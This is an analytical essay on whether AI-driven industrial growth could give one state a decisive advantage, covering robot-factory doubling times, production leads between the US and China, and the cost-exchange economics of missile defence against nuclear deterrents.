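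But reducers do show a weakness in Binder's method. Even with 398 industries, each category covers many products, so its average can hide a shortage of one essential part. One commenter on his series had the same worry about advanced computer chips, which might hold up growth by the fourth doubling even if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that the economy could devote more resources to making them. Those resources would help only if such a complicated industry could expand in time. Binder also acknowledged that his categories could be hiding a bottleneck.

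### Wartime production

The Second World War shows how fast factories can expand under pressure. Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after governments suddenly needed far more of a product. The last column converts the later growth rates into doubling times.

| | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
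| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | almost none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Even without robots, American fighter output grew faster than Binder's automated economy would. The United States moved factories and workers from cars to weapons, so fighter output could multiply while the economy as a whole grew much more slowly. A state could expand interceptor production in the same way. Raising interceptors' share of its industrial capacity from 0.1% to 10% would allow nearly seven doublings without an industrial explosion, though a rival could convert its factories too.

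A country can convert its existing factories to weapons production only once. After that, weapons output can grow no faster than industry itself. Denain and Rivière also note that wartime production fell sharply when the demand ended. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

The more recent examples are less impressive. Western governments increased shell production for Ukraine without taking over their economies, and output doubled only about every 16 months. Ukraine's production of small drones, however, started in workshops rather than conventional factories and reached more than 2 million a year.

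### What could slow the doublings

Construction time is the most obvious objection to fast growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no obstacle, and at least two years in most Western countries. The same delay slows growth more when growth would otherwise be faster. For example, an economy that could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year with no delay would double in about ten months. If new machines took a year to start producing, the rate would fall to about 0.49 and the doubling time would rise to 17 months.

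Binder replies that builders do not commit all the materials on the first day, so the average delay is only about half the construction time. A two-year building project therefore behaves like a one-year delay. With plants running round the clock, his model gives a doubling time of about 15 months if buildings have a one-year delay and equipment takes three months to deliver, and about 18 months if the delays are two years for buildings and six months for equipment. Long construction times are thus compatible with growth that is fast by historical standards. They are a much bigger problem for forecasts of doubling in four months, because making the machines more productive barely helps when the delay is longer than the doubling time.

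Permits slow construction, and governments can refuse them. Binder's first estimate allows an average delay of six months for buildings, much less than many Western projects need, and his faster estimates assume that regulation causes no delay. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Hadshar's note, says in its summary of a podcast with Binder that he expects a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation. Given the delays in his own model, 18 months seems a safer guess.

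Binder also has a political answer. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would profit instead. If the United States and China both stopped, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting. He is probably right that some government would eventually allow it. But that doesn't determine how fast a particular nuclear-armed country would grow, since its government could be ahead in AI while its courts and planning offices delayed its power stations for years.

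Energy looks like a more serious problem than metals. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would wreck the climate. He calculates that an economy would double in about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power, and 18 on solar power and batteries. These figures exclude construction delays. His solar estimate assumes batteries that store four hours of electricity. When a commenter objected that this was far too little for reliable power, Binder agreed, so solar growth could be slower.

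Copper is the metal most likely to limit growth. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require miners to extract roughly as much copper as they have in all of history. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper and would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper sits inside ordinary rock minerals, and the energy needed to extract it may rise a hundredfold or more.

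Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires are thicker, and iron is plentiful. Mining also accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. The argument seems right for the world as a whole. But Binder models an economy that does not trade, and a single country in that position could have trouble. Dysprosium, an element used in heat-resistant magnets, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, and an American government racing China could not count on buying it.

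Many economists doubt that growth will speed up much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* outlines the standard theories. In older models, income per person stops rising once an economy has fully exploited its technology, while newer ones explain continued growth through new ideas, better health and better education. Advanced economies such as the United States have grown slowly but fairly steadily. Binder mentions a well-known estimate that AI will add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade, but objects that it assumes the AI systems of 2023 will hardly improve.

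His main reply is that the standard theories assume nobody can manufacture workers, whereas a fully automated economy could keep growing without new ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion: fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. So the main disagreement is about whether full automation will happen, and Binder's tables cannot settle that. Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

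Some economists also argue that growth slows down because the tasks that machines can't do become expensive and take up more of the economy. This is a good reason to expect GDP to grow more slowly than factory output, since people may always want human nurses and singers, but it matters less for weapons production. Binder considers the harder case, in which people must still do one in every 20 tasks in production. He argues that workers freed from the other 19 could move into the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining work quickly and that it doesn't require rare skills, such as the ability to design chipmaking equipment. Even then, a 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. A thousandfold increase takes about ten, so somebody would have to automate the last tasks along the way.

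## Production lead: when being ahead becomes decisive

A production lead is how many months or years earlier one state reaches each level of output than a rival on the same path of industrial growth. How much the lead matters depends on how much the leader can grow in that time.

### Turning months into multiples

Suppose two states both double their output every *D* months, and one runs *L* months behind the other. If output starts at *Y*₀, the leader produces *Y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. The rival produces what the leader produced *L* months earlier, which is *Y*₀ × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*). Dividing the leader's output by the rival's cancels the starting size and the date, and leaves the ratio between them:

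*R* = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The ratio depends only on how many doublings occur during the lead time, and it stays constant as long as both states follow the same growth path.

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by seven months. Suppose one of two equally sized states had the same lead in industry. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, times as much as its rival. If output doubled every three months, it would produce about five times as much. With a one-year lead and monthly doubling, the leader would always be 12 doublings ahead and would produce 4,096 times as much.

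| Production lead | 18-month doubling | 12-month doubling | 6-month doubling | 3-month doubling | 1-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 128 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 2.5 | 4 | 16 | 256 | about 17 million |

Most estimated doubling times for robot factories built with existing technology fall in or near the 12- and 18-month columns. Monthly doubling would need machines that nobody has designed. If output doubled every year, a state would need a lead of three years and four months to produce ten times as much as its rival, and a lead of ten years to produce a thousand times as much. The lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner describes would let it produce two to eight times as much.

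### Unequal sizes and unequal speeds

Real rivals don't start out equal, so the ratio has to include their sizes. According to *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), an assessment by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, China accounts for nearly 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output and the United States for around 12%. American factories therefore produce about a third as much as Chinese ones. If output doubled every year, a seven-month lead would raise that to about half. To draw level, the United States would need a lead of about 18 months, or a little under five months if output doubled every three months. The output shares probably exaggerate China's advantage, because gross output counts a part again each time one factory sells it to another, but even a much smaller gap could cancel a seven-month lead.

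In the long run, a difference in growth rate matters more than a head start, because it changes the ratio between the two states' output every year. If one state doubles its output every 12 months and another every 18, the ratio doubles every three years. After 21 months, the faster state would have gained as much as it would from a seven-month head start if both doubled yearly, and its advantage would keep growing.

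This could work against the country that is ahead in AI. If the United States started seven months early but doubled production only every 18 months because of slow permits, while an equal-sized China doubled every 12, China would overtake it 14 months after starting.

### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if economic growth kept speeding up. He describes the essay as speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

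Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson thinks AGI, meaning AI that can do any task a person can, would change this. Countries could use their output to add labour by building more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would rise over time.

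He illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The equation assumes that the growth rate equals *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If one economy starts out growing at 3% a year and another half its size starts out growing at 1.5%, the larger economy will be 3.5 times as big after 20 years, 11 times after 30 years, and about 100 times after 33 years.

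The smaller economy in this example is always 33 years behind. But the larger economy's doubling time falls from about 23 years at the start to little more than two years by year 30, so its 33-year lead spans more and more doublings. Soon after year 33 the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the growth path. Davidson says the leader would produce the vast majority of the world's goods only if its output eventually doubled every couple of years. He thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

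The fall in robot costs that Davidson and Hadshar describe would have the same effect within a few years. If the stock of robots first took a year to double and costs halved every three doublings, a country with a seven-month lead would have 1.5 times as many robots as its rival at the beginning and about five times as many a little over five years later.

Davidson accepts that trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc, the bloc would be the larger economy and, under the equation, would outgrow the United States. He concludes that the argument works only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output.

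He thinks the United States could get there through AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a similar rise would take America to about 70%. This works only if the eightfold rise applies to American output relative to everyone else's, since multiplying America's current share of about a quarter by eight would exceed 100%. Britain's rise also took generations. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc looks more plausible than a single country.

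Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If trade stopped, for example, the United States would have to rediscover the methods of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson isn't convinced. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave America's share of the total unchanged. Output would be growing so fast that countries would soon recover, and America might get good terms just by threatening a break.

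His example depends on everyone losing equally. If America had 60% of world output, and its production fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's fell to half, the two sides would produce the same amount. China could make an unequal loss more likely. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's "chokehold" on the raw materials and parts, such as magnets and batteries, that makers of industrial robots and humanoids depend on.

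Davidson takes copying most seriously. The leading country has to invent new technology, but others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they caught up in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories. The first robots able to build more robots might then be in Germany.

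Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He is unsure whether any government would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also try.

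How much copying helps a rival would depend partly on how far ahead the leader is in AI. Engineers who need six months to take a machine apart and reproduce it would fall further behind a country that replaces its designs every month, but a rival with AI systems nearly as good as the leader's could copy faster.

Davidson also asks whether a bloc that left everyone else behind would set a dangerous precedent, since 51% of its members could later do the same to the other 49%. He thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

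Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company. He supposes it acquires physical capital worth $1 trillion, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and keeps a monopoly on the best AI for another nine months. To pass the rest of the world in that time, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against this happening immediately after AGI, since he expects a doubling time of about a year. He later added that it looks more plausible if a burst of rapid software progress comes first.

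### Simulating a head start

Tobias Sytsma (2026) studied the same question for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. His economic model has a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. He gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months and then let it fade. Over thousands of runs, he varied how quickly technology spread, how quickly investment responded and how much each advantage strengthened the others.

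A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides returned to parity, which happened in about one run in five. After a three-month head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how fast investment responded. After a 24-month head start, it did so in 58% to 62%. In the runs that neither returned to parity nor reached a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

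These percentages are not forecasts. Sytsma drew each assumption evenly from a wide range. One assumption was whether a lead in AI quality widens by itself, with values from −0.3 (it shrinks) to 0.5 (it grows quickly). About five in eight runs therefore assumed a widening lead, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. He also assumed that AI can replace human workers completely.

Sytsma's results are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. He let the follower begin a strong campaign to deny the leader technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer. This prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases where AI progress fed on itself, but in 93% of cases where it didn't. Even with self-feeding progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would give a rival with nuclear weapons a long time to see it coming.

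### Dominance without an attack

Davidson's leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage by producing more than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Like Shulman, Davidson thinks such a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, if it did so before its growth slowed and other countries caught up. He doesn't know whether a country with only 60% of output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

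He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country. That is a large omission when one of them has nuclear weapons, as Russia's case shows.

Pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly available AI models that are several years behind the best ones. Russia has almost no AI industry or chip manufacturing, and it would be taking a serious risk if its armed forces depended on another country's systems. If Russia's AI and industry both lag by three years, and output doubles every year, the United States would pull ahead by another factor of eight. The US economy, now about 15 times larger than Russia's, would become 120 times larger. It could then match Russia's entire output with less than 1% of its own.

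*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how Russia might experience this. Russia's influence through trade and oil would shrink, leaving it with the "binary and unreliable" influence of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities may deter an invasion, but it is much less useful in negotiating a trade deal. The political collapse described in the essay would resemble the Soviet Union's, which the economic strain of the arms race helped cause.

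The Soviet collapse is less encouraging for the leader than it looks, because Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear weapons and can still destroy American cities 35 years later, despite its much smaller economy. Russia would still have its 1,796 deployed warheads even if its economy shrank further relative to the leader's. The leader would have to spend part of its surplus on destroying, intercepting or surviving them, or expand only in ways that Moscow never considered worth a nuclear threat.

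In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill consider a bolder claim, that having double a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But today's American economy is nearly four doublings larger than Russia's, and its weapons are not 120 years more advanced. A country can grow by building more of the same factories, and this alone won't give it better submarine detectors. The claim is more convincing if the growth comes mainly from new technology.

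### Does the leader in AI also have the factories?

The worked cases above treat a lead in AI as if it were a lead in industry. The United States is ahead in AI, but the measured gap is only a few months, and researchers disagree about its size.

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model to date and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It placed the best openly released Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with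 six to ten months for most of 2025.

Later reports point in opposite directions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, China's less mature chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%, but that is a difference in performance and can't be compared directly with a delay in months. Most of these tests cover only released models, so they may miss better ones that companies keep private.

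The disagreement makes only a modest difference for industry if output doubles yearly, because with a lead of four to nine months, the leader would produce 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as its rival. If output doubled every three months, the same lead would mean producing 2.5 to eight times as much.

China's strength in manufacturing may matter more. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. An article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard contrasts the American focus on office work and AGI with China's priority of putting AI into physical industries where it already has scale. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China's advantage is its ability to deploy technology quickly, after decades of automating its factories.

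Surveys of AI use are more mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4% in China. But someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email counts as a user, so these figures are weak evidence about robots in factories.

Historical evidence supports caution about both the United States and China. *Engines of power* (2023), an academic article comparing AI with electricity, argues that such general-purpose technologies affect armed forces late and indirectly, and that they favour armed forces connected to a strong industrial base in that technology. For AI, that base would include chips and data centres, where the United States is ahead, and robots and batteries, where China is strong. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AGI would bring a state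 power only if it could do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that states might sometimes fail to turn AGI into power.

A country can also lead in one industry while falling behind in most others. An episode listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026 considers whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Davidson and the guest, Avi Parrack, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If that happened, a country with fewer factories could still have far more interceptors in orbit.

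### Turning the lead into weapons

Once a state has the AI, it still needs time to build or convert factories. Its production lead is therefore its AI lead, plus the time its rival needs for this work, minus the time it needs itself. If, in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates, an American factory takes 24 months and a Chinese one takes nine, Pimpale's seven-month American lead in AI becomes an eight-month Chinese lead in production. An emergency programme that ignored the usual permits could narrow the difference.

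Converting existing factories is quicker. An article for the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy group, recommends the mobilisation of 1940 as a model for the AI race because Franklin Roosevelt's government worked with private manufacturers instead of nationalising them. American fighter output doubled about every eight months during the war. At that rate, a state that started converting seven months before an equal rival would have about 1.8 times the rival's output.

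Even then, conversion took years. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars only in early 1942, more than a year after the government began asking them for weapons. The work took longer where existing plants were unsuitable. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and reached a rate of one bomber an hour in 1944. China has far more civilian industry to convert than the United States does, so conversion might help the state that is behind in AI.

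The leader would need to keep its AI lead throughout the two to five years that Pimpale estimates it would take to build the means of a disarming strike. A rival seven months behind would have AI at least as good as the leader's was at the start for 17 to 53 months of that time. The leader's AI would have improved too, and Pimpale expects any lead to widen because better AI helps researchers build the next system. He also thinks companies will leak fewer secrets to one another once governments treat AI as a matter of national security. But he says the American lead "could easily reverse", and that China would benefit if powerful AI took longer to arrive, because China has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres.

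Neither country could quickly replace the hardware it lacked. Sytsma cites construction times of two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory and 15 months to five and a half years for a data centre. A state short of either at the start would probably still be short several years later, even if it had the better software for some of that time.

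## Cost-exchange ratio: what it costs a rival to keep up

A rival can keep up with a state that has a production lead by adding missiles faster than the leader can cancel them, even if it can't match the leader weapon for weapon. The cost-exchange ratio measures the cost of this competition. In this section, the "defender" is the state that builds the missile defence, even if it also plans to strike first, and the "rival" is the state that relies on missiles to retaliate.

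### Marginal and total cost

Suppose the rival spends an extra Δ*A* on missiles, and the defender then spends Δ*D* to bring the expected damage back to its old level. The marginal cost-exchange ratio is *E* = Δ*D*/Δ*A*. If *E* is 3, the defender spends three dollars to offset each extra dollar the rival spends. The total ratio is everything the defender has spent divided by everything the rival has spent, including radars and the missiles that existed before the competition began.

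The two ratios can differ widely because a missile defence has large fixed costs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) describes a design for Nike-X, the American system then under development, that protects 30 areas for $16.9 billion. Radars account for $12 billion of that, and about 3,900 interceptors account for the rest. The average cost is $4.3 million per interceptor, but adding one more at an existing site costs only $1.25 million. A government deciding whether to start building has to consider the total cost, while a rival deciding whether to add one more missile cares about the marginal cost.

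### The Pentagon's calculations in 1964

Offsetting one more Soviet missile would have cost the United States far more than the price of one more interceptor. The Pentagon's analysts assumed that Soviet planners would hit undefended cities first, which gave the United States a reason to defend more places, each with a $400 million radar installation. They also assumed that a missile aimed at a defended city would release about ten objects that interceptors would have to deal with. They priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. Offsetting each additional one would have cost the United States $80 million if it wanted to keep half of its industry intact, and $500 million, or 20 times the missile's price, if it wanted to keep 80% intact.

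The analysts then assumed that the United States could destroy some Soviet missiles in their silos and intercept the rest. The table shows how this changes the ratio. The second column is the analysts' cost of offsetting a missile divided by the missile's $25 million price, and the other ratios come directly from the analysts.

| American industry surviving | Defences alone, marginal | With silo strikes, three missiles per site, marginal | With silo strikes, one missile per site, marginal | With silo strikes, one missile per site, total |
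|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3 | 4.3 |

Striking silos helped greatly while the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, because one American warhead could destroy all three. It could have doubled or tripled the ratio by spreading the missiles out. The analysts acknowledged that the ratio "is not entirely the option of the defense".

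Submarines made the defender's position worse. When the analysts raised the number of Soviet missiles that American weapons couldn't target from 100 to 250, the cost of saving 60% of American industry rose from $11 billion to $27 billion. The extra 150 missiles would have cost the Soviet Union about $3 billion at the study's prices, so the United States would have had to spend more than five dollars to offset each dollar the Soviets spent.

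The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (September 1964) defines an exchange rate as what the United States must spend, for each dollar the Soviet Union spends to overcome American defences, to keep a given share of Americans alive. It prices Soviet weapons as if American companies had made them. This puts both sides' costs in the same currency, but it doesn't show how much an arms race would burden the Soviet economy. The same problem would arise if only one side had AI engineers, since the two countries could then pay very different amounts for the same weapon.

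### From McNamara to Nitze

By late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy the Nike-X missile defense system, and Congress had voted money to prepare for production. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised against defending cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He thought the Soviet Union needed a deterrent as much as the United States did and would enlarge its forces until it had one again, leaving the United States no safer than before.

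McNamara had American experience to support him. The United States had spent about $4 billion on missile defence research since 1955. It had spent only $1.2 billion on penetration aids, the decoys and similar devices that help warheads get through defences, and he believed this was enough to beat any defence the Soviet Union was likely to build.

The planned American responses to Soviet defences were also fairly cheap. McNamara estimated that a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. A Pentagon budget paper, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, allowed $2.9 billion over five years to replace older Minuteman missiles with newer ones, some carrying several warheads, and $1.1 billion to develop the Poseidon submarine missile. Another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* priced penetration aids for the existing Polaris submarine missiles at $333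 million. The total, about $4.3 billion, is roughly a fifth of the estimated Soviet cost. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of producing Poseidon and includes missiles that the United States might have replaced anyway.

According to *U.S. Nuclear Power*, a newspaper report of his Senate testimony in early 1967, McNamara conceded that the United States could pay $40 billion for a large defence over several years. He opposed it because the Soviet Union "would take action to offset it". In his speech that September, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he again said that money was not the issue. He was worried about the marginal cost-exchange ratio, which a richer country could not escape simply by paying for the initial defence.

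Estimates of the total cost soon fell. A later Pentagon paper held by the National Security Archive describes defences against certain Soviet attacks for $10 billion and $20 billion, down from earlier estimates of $20 billion to $30 billion for similar systems. The estimates fell partly because they assumed less than a full-scale surprise attack on cities, so the cost of stopping a given attack fell by less than the figures suggest.

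In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan, made the ratio a test for Reagan's missile defence programme. He first said a defence must be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it should be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add missiles. In 1986 he made clear that the defender's costs must also stay below the cost of countermeasures. Costlow (2022) quotes both versions in *A Curious Criterion*. In the notation above, *E* must be less than 1 even if the rival chooses the cheapest response.

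Nitze later wrote that American technology couldn't pass his test at the time. The Heritage Foundation and the Soviet Union, neither of them neutral, disagreed about the ratio. Heritage's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in the mid-1980s that the ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose Reagan's programme. It also cited a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1% to 2% as much as the American system, which would put the ratio between 50 and 100.

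Costlow, who worked on missile defence policy at the Pentagon, thinks the test is given too much weight. The United States paid about $13 billion for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* although a far cheaper weapon could probably sink it. He argues that a defence able to stop 200 missiles could be worth having even at an unfavourable ratio, because of what it protects. That is persuasive when the rival is North Korea, but the ratio still matters against a great power because it determines how long the rival's force will stay below 200. Costlow also notes that Nitze's test assumes the rival has the money and the will to keep building.

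### Could AI invert the ratio?

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, which lowers the cost-exchange ratio *E* from 10 to 0.1. The tenfold fall in cost he forecasts would lower it only to 1. The example also depends on one interceptor being enough for each missile.

Pimpale's main evidence is the spending of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales take 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to the products and launches they sell. He argues AI could do nearly all the office work and much of the engineering.

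The accounts support a smaller fall than he forecasts. If AI made research and administration completely free, the company that spends about half its money on production would only halve its costs, and the other would cut its costs to about a third. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would have to drop by about 80% at the first company and 68% at the second. For a hundredfold fall, they would have to drop by 97% or more.

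Pimpale partly answers this. Production costs include the salaries of test and quality engineers, and the prices of bought components include other firms' research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. AI could therefore lower costs throughout the supply chain. Defence products also carry extra paperwork and security rules, which add to their cost. A tenfold fall in cost is possible on this reasoning, but it depends on suppliers automating too.

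A deeper problem is that company accounts show average spending, while the spending race depends on marginal cost. Part of Rocket Lab's research budget, for example, goes to future rockets and doesn't affect the cost of building one more of its current ones. A company making 100,000 interceptors would spread its research spending over so many units that using AI to reduce it could save little per interceptor. Pimpale also cites a 2021 score that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. That score indicates that AI could affect the work, but it doesn't measure how far prices would fall.

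In his longer analysis, Pimpale estimates the price of one real interceptor. The United States paid about $70 million for each of its long-range interceptors, according to 2011 testimony. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could make one for a quarter of that without AI, and that AI would bring the price down to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that he doesn't expect AI to make much cheaper. With the silo included, the price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He suggests keeping several interceptors in each battery to share the cost. Robots that could pour concrete would help more, though his forecast does not rely on them.

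### When a bigger economy can afford a bad ratio

A defender with a large enough economy can afford an unfavourable ratio. Suppose the rival produces *Y* a year and spends a fraction *a* of it on new missiles. The defender must spend *EaY* to cancel them. If the defender produces *R* times as much as the rival and devotes a fraction *d* to defence, it has *dRY* to spend. It keeps up only if *dRY* is at least *EaY*, which simplifies to

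*R* ≥ *E* × *a*/*d*

If both states devote the same share of output to the race, the defender wins only when its output advantage exceeds the cost-exchange ratio. If the two states start at the same size and grow at the same rate, the defender would therefore need these production leads to break even.

| Cost-exchange ratio | Lead needed, 12-month doubling | Lead needed, 6-month doubling | Lead needed, 3-month doubling |
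|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 52 months | 26 months | 13 months |

Suppose the defender produces four times as much as its rival, which is a two-year lead if output doubles every year. The rival buys 100 missiles at Pimpale's price of $1 million each, for $100 million. If the defender uses one interceptor per missile at $10 million each, it pays $1 billion, which is two and a half times as large a share of its output as the rival spends. If interceptors fall to $1 million each, the defender pays $100 million, a quarter of the rival's share.

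If the rival puts four stored warheads on each missile, at almost no cost, and the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead to be safe, the defender needs 800 interceptors. These cost $800 million, which brings the ratio back to 8. The defender would have to spend twice the rival's share of output or wait until its lead had doubled again. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, the defender would spend only $80 million and win easily. The outcome in this case depends on whether AI makes interceptors ten or a hundred times cheaper.

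By the same rule, the United States could already win a spending race against Russia at a ratio of 10, because its economy is about 15 times larger. Yet it hasn't escaped Russian deterrence. One reason is that it would have to counter Russia's existing warheads before it began to keep up with new ones. The ratio also rises as the defender accepts less damage. In the 1964 figures for defences alone, it was about 10 if the United States accepted losing 30% of its industry and 20 if it accepted losing 20%, and either loss would still deter any American president.

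A first strike would improve the defender's cost-exchange ratio. If it destroyed, hypothetically, 95 of every 100 new missiles, the rival would have to build 20 for each one the defender had to intercept. A ratio of 10 would fall to 0.5, not counting the cost of the weapons used in the strike. This is the best argument for Pimpale's plan, but the threat of such a strike also gives the rival a reason to put its new missiles on submarines.

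### The rival's cheap answers

A rival could respond most quickly by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles. Russia and the United States both have large reserves of warheads in storage, so either could add the first several hundred for little more than the cost of installing them. China would have to make most of its extra warheads.

The defender can also put many interceptors on one rocket. Pimpale notes that the part of an interceptor that hits the warhead can be very light, because it destroys by collision, while a nuclear warhead can't shrink much. American engineers explored versions weighing as little as 10 pounds, so one rocket could carry dozens. An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are still burning destroys every warhead on board, but it must already be overhead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number of orbiting interceptors needed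 to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600. Pimpale guesses that each would cost about $200,000 including launch, so 1,600 would cost $320 million. The same interceptors could also cover launches elsewhere, but if the rival fired several missiles together from one place, the defender would need the same number again for each additional missile.

Decoys give interceptors more targets to chase, but they take up room that a missile could use for warheads. Pentagon analysts called this loss "virtual attrition" in September 1964. Russia faces a similar trade-off today. Pimpale says its Sarmat missile can carry either 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangard gliders, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere to avoid interceptors. If Russia chose the gliders, missile defences would have reduced each missile's load by 13 warheads without firing an interceptor.

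A rival can also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range, and has built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to explode off a coastal city. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* names stealth bombers as another option. Each of these weapons could force the defender to buy another kind of defence.

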